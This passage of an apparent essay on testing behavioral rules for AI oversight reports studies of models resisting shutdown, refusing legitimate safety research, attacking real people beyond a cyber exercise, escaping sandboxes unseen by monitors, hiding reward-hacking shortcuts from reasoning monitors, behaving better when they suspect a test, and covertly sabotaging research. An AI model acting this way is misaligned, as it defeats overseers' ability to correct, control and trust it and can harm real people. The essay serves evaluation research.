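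Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, gives Earman and Roberts a similar answer. He argues that physicists' laws can be testable without listing the disturbing factors, because physicists have methods for dealing with them. This suggests that an overseer can accept a hedge to the extent that she can find out what interfered.

### Repairing a rule

An overseer who finds a real exception will often want to keep her rule and add a condition. Suppose she tests a rule in 20 contexts and it fails in three, all of which have prompts that ask the model to check its work. She could add "except in these three contexts" or "except when the prompt asks the model to check its work". If none of the other 17 prompts asks for this, both conditions fit every result.

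The list of failures is an empty repair because it gives the same prediction as the original rule in any new context. The condition about checking is a legitimate repair if its new predictions come true. It predicts that the original rule will fail in other contexts where the prompt asks for a check, and will hold in the three original contexts once she deletes that request. She should write down these predictions before running the prompts, and test cases where the old and new rules disagree, because only those cases can show whether the repair improved the rule.

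All the failures may share a feature by coincidence. If a researcher looks through 50 unrelated features, each present in half of all contexts, about six will be present in all three failures by chance. Checking that a feature is also absent from all 17 successes rules out most of these, since each has only about a 1 in 131,000 chance of passing. Rare features are harder to rule out this way, because they would be absent from most of the successes anyway.

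A legitimate repair can still leave much unexplained. "The rule fails when the prompt contains a request for a check" predicts where the rule will fail but not what the model will do there, much like the restriction to distances above the Planck length. The overseer can use this exception to decide where to test. If she measures the rate of the behavior with and without the request, and both rates hold in new contexts, she has a rule that covers both situations.

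Sometimes an exception added to repair a rule makes the original rule unnecessary. An overseer who blames careless indentation might add "except when the parameter names are clear" and find that this condition predicts new cases well. If it predicts them just as well in tidily indented scripts, she should drop indentation from the rule instead of adding more conditions.

### Sine waves in MATLAB

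Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that was supposed to convert a user's code to MATLAB, a language for numerical computing, but replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The investigator attributed this to the model's strong default of plotting sine waves in MATLAB. The behavior appeared with other MATLAB prompts the investigator tested, but never with R or JavaScript.

Conversions to R and JavaScript are exceptions to the broad rule "the model replaces the user's data when it converts code". Adding "to MATLAB" to the rule is justified because the narrower rule also fits MATLAB prompts other than the one that started the investigation. If an edit produces no sine waves in 30 responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, so "never" needs some caution.

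This boundary suggests that the cause is something associated with MATLAB, and not the user's data or a general carelessness about converting code. Perhaps the model learned from many MATLAB tutorials that plot sine waves. But MATLAB differs from R and JavaScript in its name, its syntax and the work people use it for, so several further edits would be useful:

- Ask for Octave, a free language with nearly the same syntax. If the sine waves continue, the name "MATLAB" is not necessary. If they stop, the syntax is not sufficient.
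- Ask for Python with Matplotlib, a plotting library whose tutorials also often use sine waves. If the sine waves appear there too, the rule should cover more than MATLAB.
- Ask for a MATLAB program that calculates an average and plots nothing. If the model still replaces the data, the default is not only about plotting.

An overseer could also add "use exactly the data in my code" to the original request. If the sine waves disappeared, she would have found an interfering factor that users could add to their own requests, even without knowing why MATLAB has this effect.

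### "Hooked on being accepted"

The evidence is weaker for the comedy that turned dark with "I'm hooked on being accepted" but not with "I love being accepted". Both phrases express a strong liking, but only "hooked" implies dependence, which suggests that the model treated the phrase as a sign of addiction. But the model may have responded to the word "hooked" itself, or to a hint that the speaker is unhappy.

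Three replacement phrases would help to separate these explanations. The table gives the kind of story that each explanation predicts.

| Replacement phrase | The word "hooked" is the cause | The idea of dependence is the cause | A hint of unhappiness is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The idea of being accepted hooked me" | Dark | Comedy | Comedy |
| "I can't get enough of being accepted" | Comedy | Dark | Comedy |
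| "I'm sad about not being accepted" | Comedy | Comedy | Dark |

The overseer should try several phrases of each kind. If dependence turns out to be the cause, she could add "I'm hooked on being accepted" to prompts for other comedies to see whether the effect extends beyond this story.

If all the replacements leave the story a comedy, the effect might need a combination of these features or depend on the exact wording. Karvonen and colleagues found that some behaviors shifted with minor changes in phrasing for no apparent reason, such as a story's protagonist changing from "Sarah" to "Anna". If the effect depends on wording, the overseer should record only what the original phrase did to this prompt, not a rule about addiction.

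## Background conditions that tests leave unvaried

An overseer can repair a rule only after she finds an exception to it, and she can't find exceptions that depend on a condition she never varies. Suppose she gives a model 10,000 tasks, always working alone, and it cheats on 1 percent of them. It may cheat far more often alongside other agents, but her results wouldn't show it. She can compare long tasks with short ones, or easy ones with hard ones, to learn whether length or difficulty matters, but she can't learn whether working alone matters until she also tests the model alongside other agents.

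### How much the tests leave open

Call the shared condition B. Let p₁ be the rate of the behavior when B holds and p₀ the rate when it does not. If B holds in a share s of real use, the rate in real use is

r = s·p₁ + (1 − s)·p₀

Tests in which B always holds measure p₁ and give no information about p₀, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the limits

s·p₁ ≤ r ≤ s·p₁ + (1 − s)

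In the example, B is working alone and p₁ is 1 percent. If agents work alone in only 20 percent of real use, the real rate of cheating could be anywhere from 0.2 to 80.2 percent. The width of this range is 1 − s, or 80 points, and more tests would measure p₁ more exactly without narrowing it. If she doesn't know s either, the tests rule out almost no possible rate of cheating.

A few tests with other agents present help much more. If she runs 30 such tasks and sees no cheating, she can be 95 percent confident that p₀ is below about 9.5 percent, which lowers the upper limit on the cheating rate in real use from 80.2 to about 8 percent. With 300 such tasks and no cheating, the upper limit is about 1 percent.

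These limits show which values the tests exclude, but not which of the remaining values are likely. Few people would expect a model that cheats on 1 percent of tasks when alone to cheat on all of them when others are present. But an overseer's reasons for thinking that p₀ is close to p₁ have to come from outside those tests. The formula also assumes that p₁ is the same in tests and in real use whenever B holds, which fails if a second hidden condition differs between the two.

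### Being tested

Tests never vary the fact that the model is being tested, which matters if the model can tell. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, rules about its good behavior will look more reliable than they are.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this problem for the rule that models do not sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 each play a research assistant inside an AI company. Another model played the user and invented the results of the assistant's tools. The tasks gave the assistant chances to do poor work on purpose, for example on research that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. An automated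 grader flagged a few runs as sabotage, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm.

Souly and colleagues distinguish two things that might make a model suspicious. One is the task, since few real users ask for help changing an AI model's values. The other is the environment, such as a tool whose output looks fake. To separate the two, they collected records of their coworkers' ordinary work with Claude Code, a coding assistant, and reran the same tasks in the simulated environment.

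| Set of transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' recorded work | Ordinary | Real |
| The same tasks, rerun | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Sabotage scenarios | Sensitive research | Simulated |

They then showed the Claude models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. On ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance at telling simulated transcripts from real ones, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time, so the environment gave them few clues. The models still judged the sabotage scenarios more likely to come from an evaluation, often citing the high stakes in their reasoning.

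Even if nobody could exceed 62 percent accuracy with those transcripts, the rate of any behavior could differ between the two environments by up to 2 × 0.62 − 1, or 24 percentage points. A behavior with a rate of 1 percent in tests could therefore have a rate of 25 percent in real use. The true limit may be higher, because a model may respond to a cue that it doesn't use when asked to compare transcripts.

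Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task need not spoil a test. The model would also be suspicious if real users gave it the same tasks, so the test would still represent real use. In the formula, B would hold in both cases. This reasoning is right, but their table lacks a fourth row for sensitive research in a real environment. A convincing imitation of an ordinary coding session doesn't show that the imitation of high-stakes research is equally convincing.

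The testers also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test without being asked. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 percent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 percent without and 36.3 percent with. GPT-5 never did, but the testers couldn't read its reasoning, so they might have missed some mentions. A model that mentions the possibility also may not believe it. Models often mentioned it, went on with the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

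### Whether suspicion changes what a model does

By the end of 2026, models suspected they were being tested in nearly every run of some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. At that rate, a test with 500 runs would have only about 20 without stated suspicion. Finding no misbehavior in those 20 would be compatible with a misbehavior rate as high as 14 percent in such runs.

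However, the 96 percent doesn't show that suspicion changed anything, since a model might suspect a test every time and still behave as it would otherwise. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) separates how often a model suspects a test from how much the suspicion alters its behavior, and calls a model "evaluation invariant" if its behavior stays the same either way. Anthropic reported that 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high on a measure of evaluation awareness, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. A high score means that a judge thought readings of the model's internals connected the awareness to a concrete choice. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse those choices were than they would have been without the awareness.

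Comparing runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't wouldn't settle this, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion are probably also more tempting or extreme. Someone has to change what the model believes about being tested and keep everything else the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) made a rough attempt at this with an environment designed to tempt a model into cheating, adding one line to tell the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

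| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Being told made little difference for Fable 5.1 but removed about four fifths of the cheating for Fable 5.2, which undermines a rule that peralice had been ready to believe. Fable 5.2 had cheated in only about 10 percent of runs across a benchmark of such environments, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, and Anthropic seemed as though it might have solved the problem. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring program.

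The 34 percent figure may also understate Fable 5.2's rate when it doesn't suspect a test, because it may have suspected one in some runs without being told. Suppose it suspected a test in a share *a* of those runs, and that suspecting has the same effect as being told. Then 34 = 7*a* + p₀(1 − *a*), where p₀ is the rate without suspicion and the rates are in percent. If *a* is one half, p₀ is 61 percent.

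This evidence is tentative, as peralice stresses. The comparison uses a single environment, and the added line both identifies a test and mentions that someone is measuring behavior, which could prompt a model to behave well. A line of the same length about another kind of measurement, such as running time, would help separate these two effects.

A model can also use its suspicion that a situation is simulated as an excuse for overstepping its task. In 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In one, it tried to plant malicious code through people unconnected to the test. Its reasoning often described these people as simulated.

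*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated copies of the exercise, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An overseer might infer the reassuring rule that Mythos 5 attacks only when it believes nobody real will suffer, but its stated belief was a poor guide to when it would hold back. The result doesn't prove that the model knew about the harm as it attacked, because asking may have drawn its attention to a question it had not considered while working. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehavior in tests as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

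Newer models behaved better in this exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Either explanation fits the results, but only better training gives a reason to expect the same improvement in real use.

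### Other agents

Most tests give a task to one model working alone, so a rule such as "these agents rarely cheat" may hold only for agents that have never seen another agent cheat. An overseer can test this by showing some agents a teammate's cheating and others a teammate's honest work before they start their own task, then comparing the two groups. If she also varies whether the cheating is accepted or rejected, she can learn whether seeing it is enough to change an agent's behavior or whether it has to succeed.

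If agents in a large group copy one another, the share of agents without a cheating neighbor depends on how many agents cheat, which is the rate the overseer wants to predict. The formula for real use leaves out this dependence because it treats that share, s, as fixed.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose each agent has *k* neighbors who cheat independently of one another, and that having at least one cheating neighbor raises an agent's own rate from 2 to 42 percent. Then the overall rate settles where

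r = 0.02 + 0.40 × (1 − (1 − r)ᵏ)

The rate r is about 3 percent when each agent has one neighbor, about 9 percent with two, and about 35 percent with four. An overseer who tested single agents would have found 2 percent in every case. Testing pairs would not have been enough either, because the rate depends on how many others each agent can see.

### Training pressure

Some background conditions are set during a model's training, so changing the prompt cannot vary them. Overseers of reasoning models rely on the rule that a model planning to take a shortcut usually writes about it first. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, supports this rule. It reports that reasoning that spelled out how the model meant to subvert its task was common, and that an older model, GPT-4o, was very effective at spotting such cases by reading that reasoning.

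Google found a condition on which this rule depends. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

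Shortcuts had become more common, but anyone who tracked only the model's words would have concluded that they had fallen by more than half. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features of the solutions, silent shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). A monitor that catches every stated shortcut and no silent ones would have gone from catching 89 percent of shortcuts to 64 percent.

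Google also had a comparison that suggests the penalty was the cause. In a similar run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Both runs were small and neither was part of training a released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

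An overseer who learned from this case to ask developers whether they penalize reasoning could still miss other causes of the same outcome. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training with a KL penalty, a common technique that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behavior. Although the penalty was not aimed at statements about cheating, models trained this way learned to cheat while their reasoning described a real attempt at the problem.

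The rule also assumes that the model needs to write in order to plan. AISI tested this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A rule established on the earlier models would have held partly because they could do so little without written working.

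Monitoring a model's actions instead of its reasoning avoids this dependence, but rules about such monitoring can fail too. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can reach), 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only actions. The figure for earlier models was below 15 percent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The 16 percent figure depends on those refusals, which might not continue under other instructions.

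### Unclear instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on, even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Many readers took this as evidence for the rule that these models resist shutdown, perhaps from something like self-preservation.

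In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda varied a condition that earlier shutdown tests had left fixed. The prompt in those tests asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting it. This suggests a rule other than self-preservation, that these models keep working on the task when their instructions conflict.

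Palisade's researchers then varied the instructions further in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). The results depended partly on how clearly and strongly the prompt asked for compliance, but some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to. In some settings, a model did so in up to 97 percent of runs. Models were also less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user, which was surprising because developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more authority.

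Ambiguity therefore accounts for much of the original result but not for all the later ones. The original tests are still useful despite their unclear wording, because people often give models conflicting instructions without noticing. An overseer needs to know the rate of the behavior under clear and unclear prompts, and to have an estimate of how common each kind of prompt is.

### Finding what the tests share

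Nobody suspected a problem with instruction priority until someone read the prompts with that question in mind. An overseer can search more systematically by comparing her tests with records of real use. Souly and colleagues asked models to tell the two apart, and the reasons the models gave are as useful as their accuracy. If the models keep citing high stakes, for example, she can vary the stakes in her tests. A statistical comparison of length, language, tools and number of participants would find other conditions to vary, including some that a model doesn't mention.

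Records of real use can also support a rule. In the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. AISI's staff then saw the same behavior in their own work, when it declined to reformat descriptions of the scenarios because the research involved deception. Two such incidents show that the refusals were not simply a product of the simulation, though they can't establish a rate.

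Once a researcher has a list of candidate conditions, she can vary them. Souly and colleagues built their scenarios from separate parts so that they could change one at a time. Refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research, and removing the threat that the model would itself be altered made no overall difference. They also varied an easily overlooked condition, the instructions to the model playing the user. These had told it to try to find misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks seem troubling, for instance by turning a request to improve a model's mathematics into one about solving pupils' homework for them. Removing that instruction made Sonnet 4.5 refuse less often and the pre-release Opus 4.5 slightly more often, so a rule about refusals drawn from the first version would have partly described the effect of the tester's instructions.

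Anthropic's alignment researchers use a similar method to judge why a model misbehaved. They consider what the model appeared to believe, what it wrote, and how its behavior changed in nearby runs and when they removed parts of the situation. They found transcripts in which models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, covertly sabotaged research at an AI company because the models objected to the experiment. Souly and colleagues had found no sabotage in their own scenarios with other models, and these transcripts are a reason not to extend that result beyond the models and scenarios they tried.

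Changing one condition at a time takes many runs if the list is long. Setting every condition at random in every run is more efficient. With ten conditions, each either on or off, and 1,000 runs, each condition is on in about 500 runs. If the behavior occurs in about 10 percent of runs, this design measures the effect of each condition with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Effects that depend on a combination of conditions are harder to find. If a behavior appears only when three particular conditions coincide, about 125 of the runs will contain that combination, and the overseer has to think of looking for it.

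Testers overlook some conditions because they all take them for granted. The overseer can find these by asking what all her tests have in common, including tests by different teams. They may all be short, involve a single user, or begin with a model that has no memory of earlier work. Almost all of them also take place where the model's actions can't hurt anyone, which is hard to vary safely. AISI deliberately enabled internet access for the Mythos 5 exercise, as was then standard in its cyber tests, and the model's actions reached real people. AISI has since dropped that standard practice. When a condition has to stay fixed, the overseer can still estimate how much of real use falls outside it and report the resulting limits along with the rate she measured.

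## Which rules to trust for oversight predictions

How much an untested condition matters depends on what the overseer wants to predict. She makes four main kinds of prediction, and each depends on a different property of the rule used to make it.

| Prediction | Example | Property that matters most | Is a descriptive rule enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in familiar use | How often will a new model invent tool results in ordinary chats? | Accuracy on a representative sample | Yes |
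| Effect of a planned change | Will renaming the parameters reduce errors? | Invariance under that change | Only if she can try the change |
| Behavior in a new setting | Will the rule hold for another firm's code? | A range of validity that covers the setting | No |
| Chance of a rare, serious act | Will an agent sabotage its user's work even once in a million uses? | Knowledge of the conditions that produce the act | Only for an upper limit |

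### Rates in familiar use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecasts the rate of misbehavior before it releases a model. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
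3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have a grading model count the responses that show each known kind. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

X → Y means that model X completes conversations that began with model Y. For example, the rate in 5.4 → 5.2 is the forecast for GPT-5.4 in real use.

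OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They measured error as a ratio, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of 2. The median error across the models studied was a factor of 1.5. The table shows five of the 20 behaviors, with rates per 100,000 responses.

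| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

A simpler, purely descriptive rule is that every rate will stay where it was with the previous model. Simulation did better than this rule on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. The score gives most weight to common behaviors, so simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled out its good one for tool results. Simulation was more useful when rates changed. It came closer than the rule on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

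Williams and colleagues also compared simulation with a traditional evaluation called Challenging Prompts, which reuses real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. But three of the misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because its prompts never elicited extremist content from any of the models. Excluding those cases narrows the gap considerably, to 9 of 10 versus 7 of 10. Simulation also gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's rates for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content, but Williams and colleagues do not treat that result as confirmatory because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

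The worst forecast was for the calculator trick, which was 21 times as common as predicted. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 complete its own users' conversations and compared the result with real use. Since the conversations came from the same period of use, any large gap had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest forecast errors came from that environment, and with a perfect one, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

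The simulated conversations also showed few signs of being tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as real use or an evaluation. It labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests as evaluations. The real conversations it mislabeled mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018 percent of real conversations and 1.2 to 26.8 percent of alignment evaluation runs. Reasoning about oversight more generally appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 62 to 76 percent of those runs. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. These figures cover ordinary chats, not sensitive tasks.

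Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and services that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the simulation is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. With these aids, a judge picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5 percent of the time, up from 11.6 percent without them; 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI has since run more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and the model drew about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol.

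None of these forecasts identifies what a behavior depends on. That isn't necessary for predicting familiar use, but the sample must be recent. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, though changes to system prompts may explain some of this.

### The effect of a planned change

OpenAI's simulation implied that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, but it didn't show how to prevent this. To work that out, the overseer needs a rule that will still hold when she makes the change she is considering.

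An overseer doesn't need an explanatory rule if she can try the planned change itself. Deployment simulation, for example, tests a replacement model by keeping the conversations fixed and changing only the model. She needs an explanatory rule when there are too many possible changes to try, or when nobody knows which are worth trying. The rule about parameter names, for example, points to an edit worth trying.

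Reports on what a model believed can also imply predictions about how it would act if conditions changed. Karvonen and colleagues discuss a system card (a developer's published safety report on a model) that reported that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as a legitimate strategy. They point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief. They recommend checking such claims by changing the prompt or the model's activations. For example, an overseer could add an explicit statement that the bypass is forbidden and count how often the model still tries it.

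### New settings

The evidence for a rule comes from one distribution of inputs, and a new setting brings another. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) call an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to explain how the model produces its output, which roughly means that other inputs that fit the explanation should lead to the same output. They prove that if the output can still vary among those inputs, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution and insufficient for another. Anyone who calls an explanation sufficient therefore has to state the distribution of inputs for which it is sufficient.

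One explanation of Gemma's error is that the parameters are called `max` and `min`. The error rate was 87 percent with the original request and 43 percent when the prompt also asked for bugs. If users only make the original request, the names are enough to predict the rate. If half of them also ask for bugs, the average rate for scripts with those names is 65 percent, which matches neither group's rate. The explanation is therefore sufficient only in the first population, even though the names might have the same effect on each kind of request in both.

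When a model explains its own output, it is often unclear which other inputs the explanation covers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore asked the model to write other inputs that fit its explanation, then compared its outputs on them with the original output. Even in this favorable test, the explanations were generally insufficient to determine the output, and larger or more accurate models did little better.

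An overseer might respond by adding conditions to a rule until the output no longer varies, but she may never reach that point with text. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, study explanations that pick out part of an input. Such a part is sufficient if every input that includes it gets the same label. They prove that every input can have a sufficient explanation only if no input forms part of another one with a different label. For example, "great" is a positive review, but it also forms part of the negative review "not great". Nine of the ten datasets they examined, which included molecules, proteins and text sentiment, had such conflicts. Tables with a fixed set of columns avoid the problem, because no complete row can form part of another.

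Prompts have the same problem as reviews, because a user can always add more text. Adding the request for bugs halved Gemma's error rate, even though the rest of the prompt stayed the same. So even a rule that quoted the whole original prompt would not determine the error rate for longer prompts that include it. Weinbauer and colleagues show that a weaker standard, which only requires the label to stay the same with high probability, can also have a ceiling that no explanation exceeds. An overseer should therefore expect any rule to have limits, and she needs to know which inputs it has covered and how the new setting differs from them.

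Williams and colleagues measured the effect of one such difference by repeating their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, in place of recent ChatGPT traffic. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With the older conversations, they still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64 percent of comparisons, where guessing would get half right. This is encouraging for outside auditors, who can't see private conversations. But both collections consist of chats, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if models' capabilities expanded suddenly.

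### Rare and serious acts

Suppose a model gets through 3,000 independent trials without once committing some serious act. If its true rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 percent. At that rate, a million uses would still produce about 1,000 such acts. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

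Even the 0.1 percent bound holds only if real use resembles the trials, and repeating prompts does not make the trials more representative. If the 3,000 trials consist of 100 prompts run 30 times each, there is about a 5 percent chance that they include no example of a kind of request that makes up 3 percent of use. The model could fail on that kind every time, so the overseer cannot rule out an overall failure rate close to 3 percent.

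Deployment simulation has the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and describes it as a complement to adversarial testing, not a replacement. The search for new kinds of misbehavior is even less sensitive. Williams and colleagues assumed it would find anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, so they can rule out only new kinds that occur more often than about 1 in 35,000.

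An explanatory rule can help by identifying which situations to test. Suppose the act happens only when an agent finds a password it was not meant to have, and agents find one in 1 in 1,000 uses. If the overseer creates that situation in all 3,000 trials and sees no failure, the bound for real use is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. That is a thousand times lower than the original bound for the same number of trials. But this bound holds only if the act never happens without such a password, because the trials don't measure how often it happens in other situations.

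Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from trials in which the act never occurred. A prompt that produces no harmful response in a few attempts may still have a small probability of producing one, which they call its elicitation probability, p. They estimate p for each prompt in a test set, either by sampling many responses or from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful text. They then convert it to a score:

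ψ = −log(−log p)

Let Q(n) be the score that only the top 1 in n prompts reach. For large n, they assume a straight line:

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the top 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability shrinks by a quarter, from −4 to −3. On the straight line, it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to −2.25 and then −1.69. The worst prompt in 100,000 is therefore forecast to produce the act about 2 percent of the time, although no prompt in the test set came near that rate.

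The method worked fairly well within the range that Jones and colleagues could check. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value in 86 percent of misuse cases. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated about a third of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72 percent of the time.

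These forecasts depend on prompts in testing and in use coming from the same distribution, a condition that Jones and colleagues acknowledge can fail when attackers adapt to the model. They also depend on the straight line continuing beyond the test data. If a model misbehaved only in response to one phrase, found in 1 in 50,000 prompts, a test set of 900 prompts would probably not include it, and the line would not reflect the misbehavior. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to a factor of 1,000, while a popular model may receive billions of prompts.

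### A science of behavior and its limits

In an essay on giving AI systems safe motivations, Joe Carlsmith argues that studying behavior on a very large scale could overcome many of these difficulties. He notes that people understand one another mainly by observing behavior, even though experiments on people are slow, expensive and ethically restricted. With an AI system, researchers can run huge numbers of controlled experiments quickly, especially if other AI systems do much of the work.

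He uses "accessible behavioral profile" to mean a system's behavior across all the inputs that can be tested safely. Researchers could measure how this profile changes with each kind of training or design, and develop theories that predict the changes. Such theories would be explanatory rules about training as well as about prompts. They could give an overseer reasons to expect a rule to hold in a new model, which a list of results for the old model cannot.

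Carlsmith also states the main objection, a problem he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Some inputs would give a system a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can safely test what it does with that opportunity or try again after a failure. The problem is worse if the system is scheming, meaning that it behaves well to gain power later, because it will try to behave like a safe system wherever people can test it.

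Bayes's rule shows how much tests can still contribute. Suppose a safe system never misbehaves in a test, and a scheming one gives itself away with probability q in each independent test. After n tests without misbehavior,

odds of scheming = prior odds × (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 in 1,000, 3,000 such tests reduce the odds to about a twentieth of what they were. If q is 0, any number of tests leaves the odds unchanged. Good behavior in tests doesn't show which value of q is right, since a safe system and a perfect schemer would produce the same results.

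Carlsmith accepts that a sufficiently capable schemer is hard to identify from behavior alone. He wants to combine behavioral study with tools for understanding a system's internals and with training that avoids producing schemers. He adds that a system needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will face, not on every possible one. People are sometimes justifiably confident without a direct test, as he is that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance. But that confidence draws on long experience of how people behave, including when they could get away with harm, and there is no comparable record for a new kind of AI system.

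The objection means that a rule established only on safe inputs should not be the sole reason for giving a system an opportunity to cause a catastrophe. It does not count against using behavioral science for the many decisions where we can recover from a mistake.

### What to record with a rule

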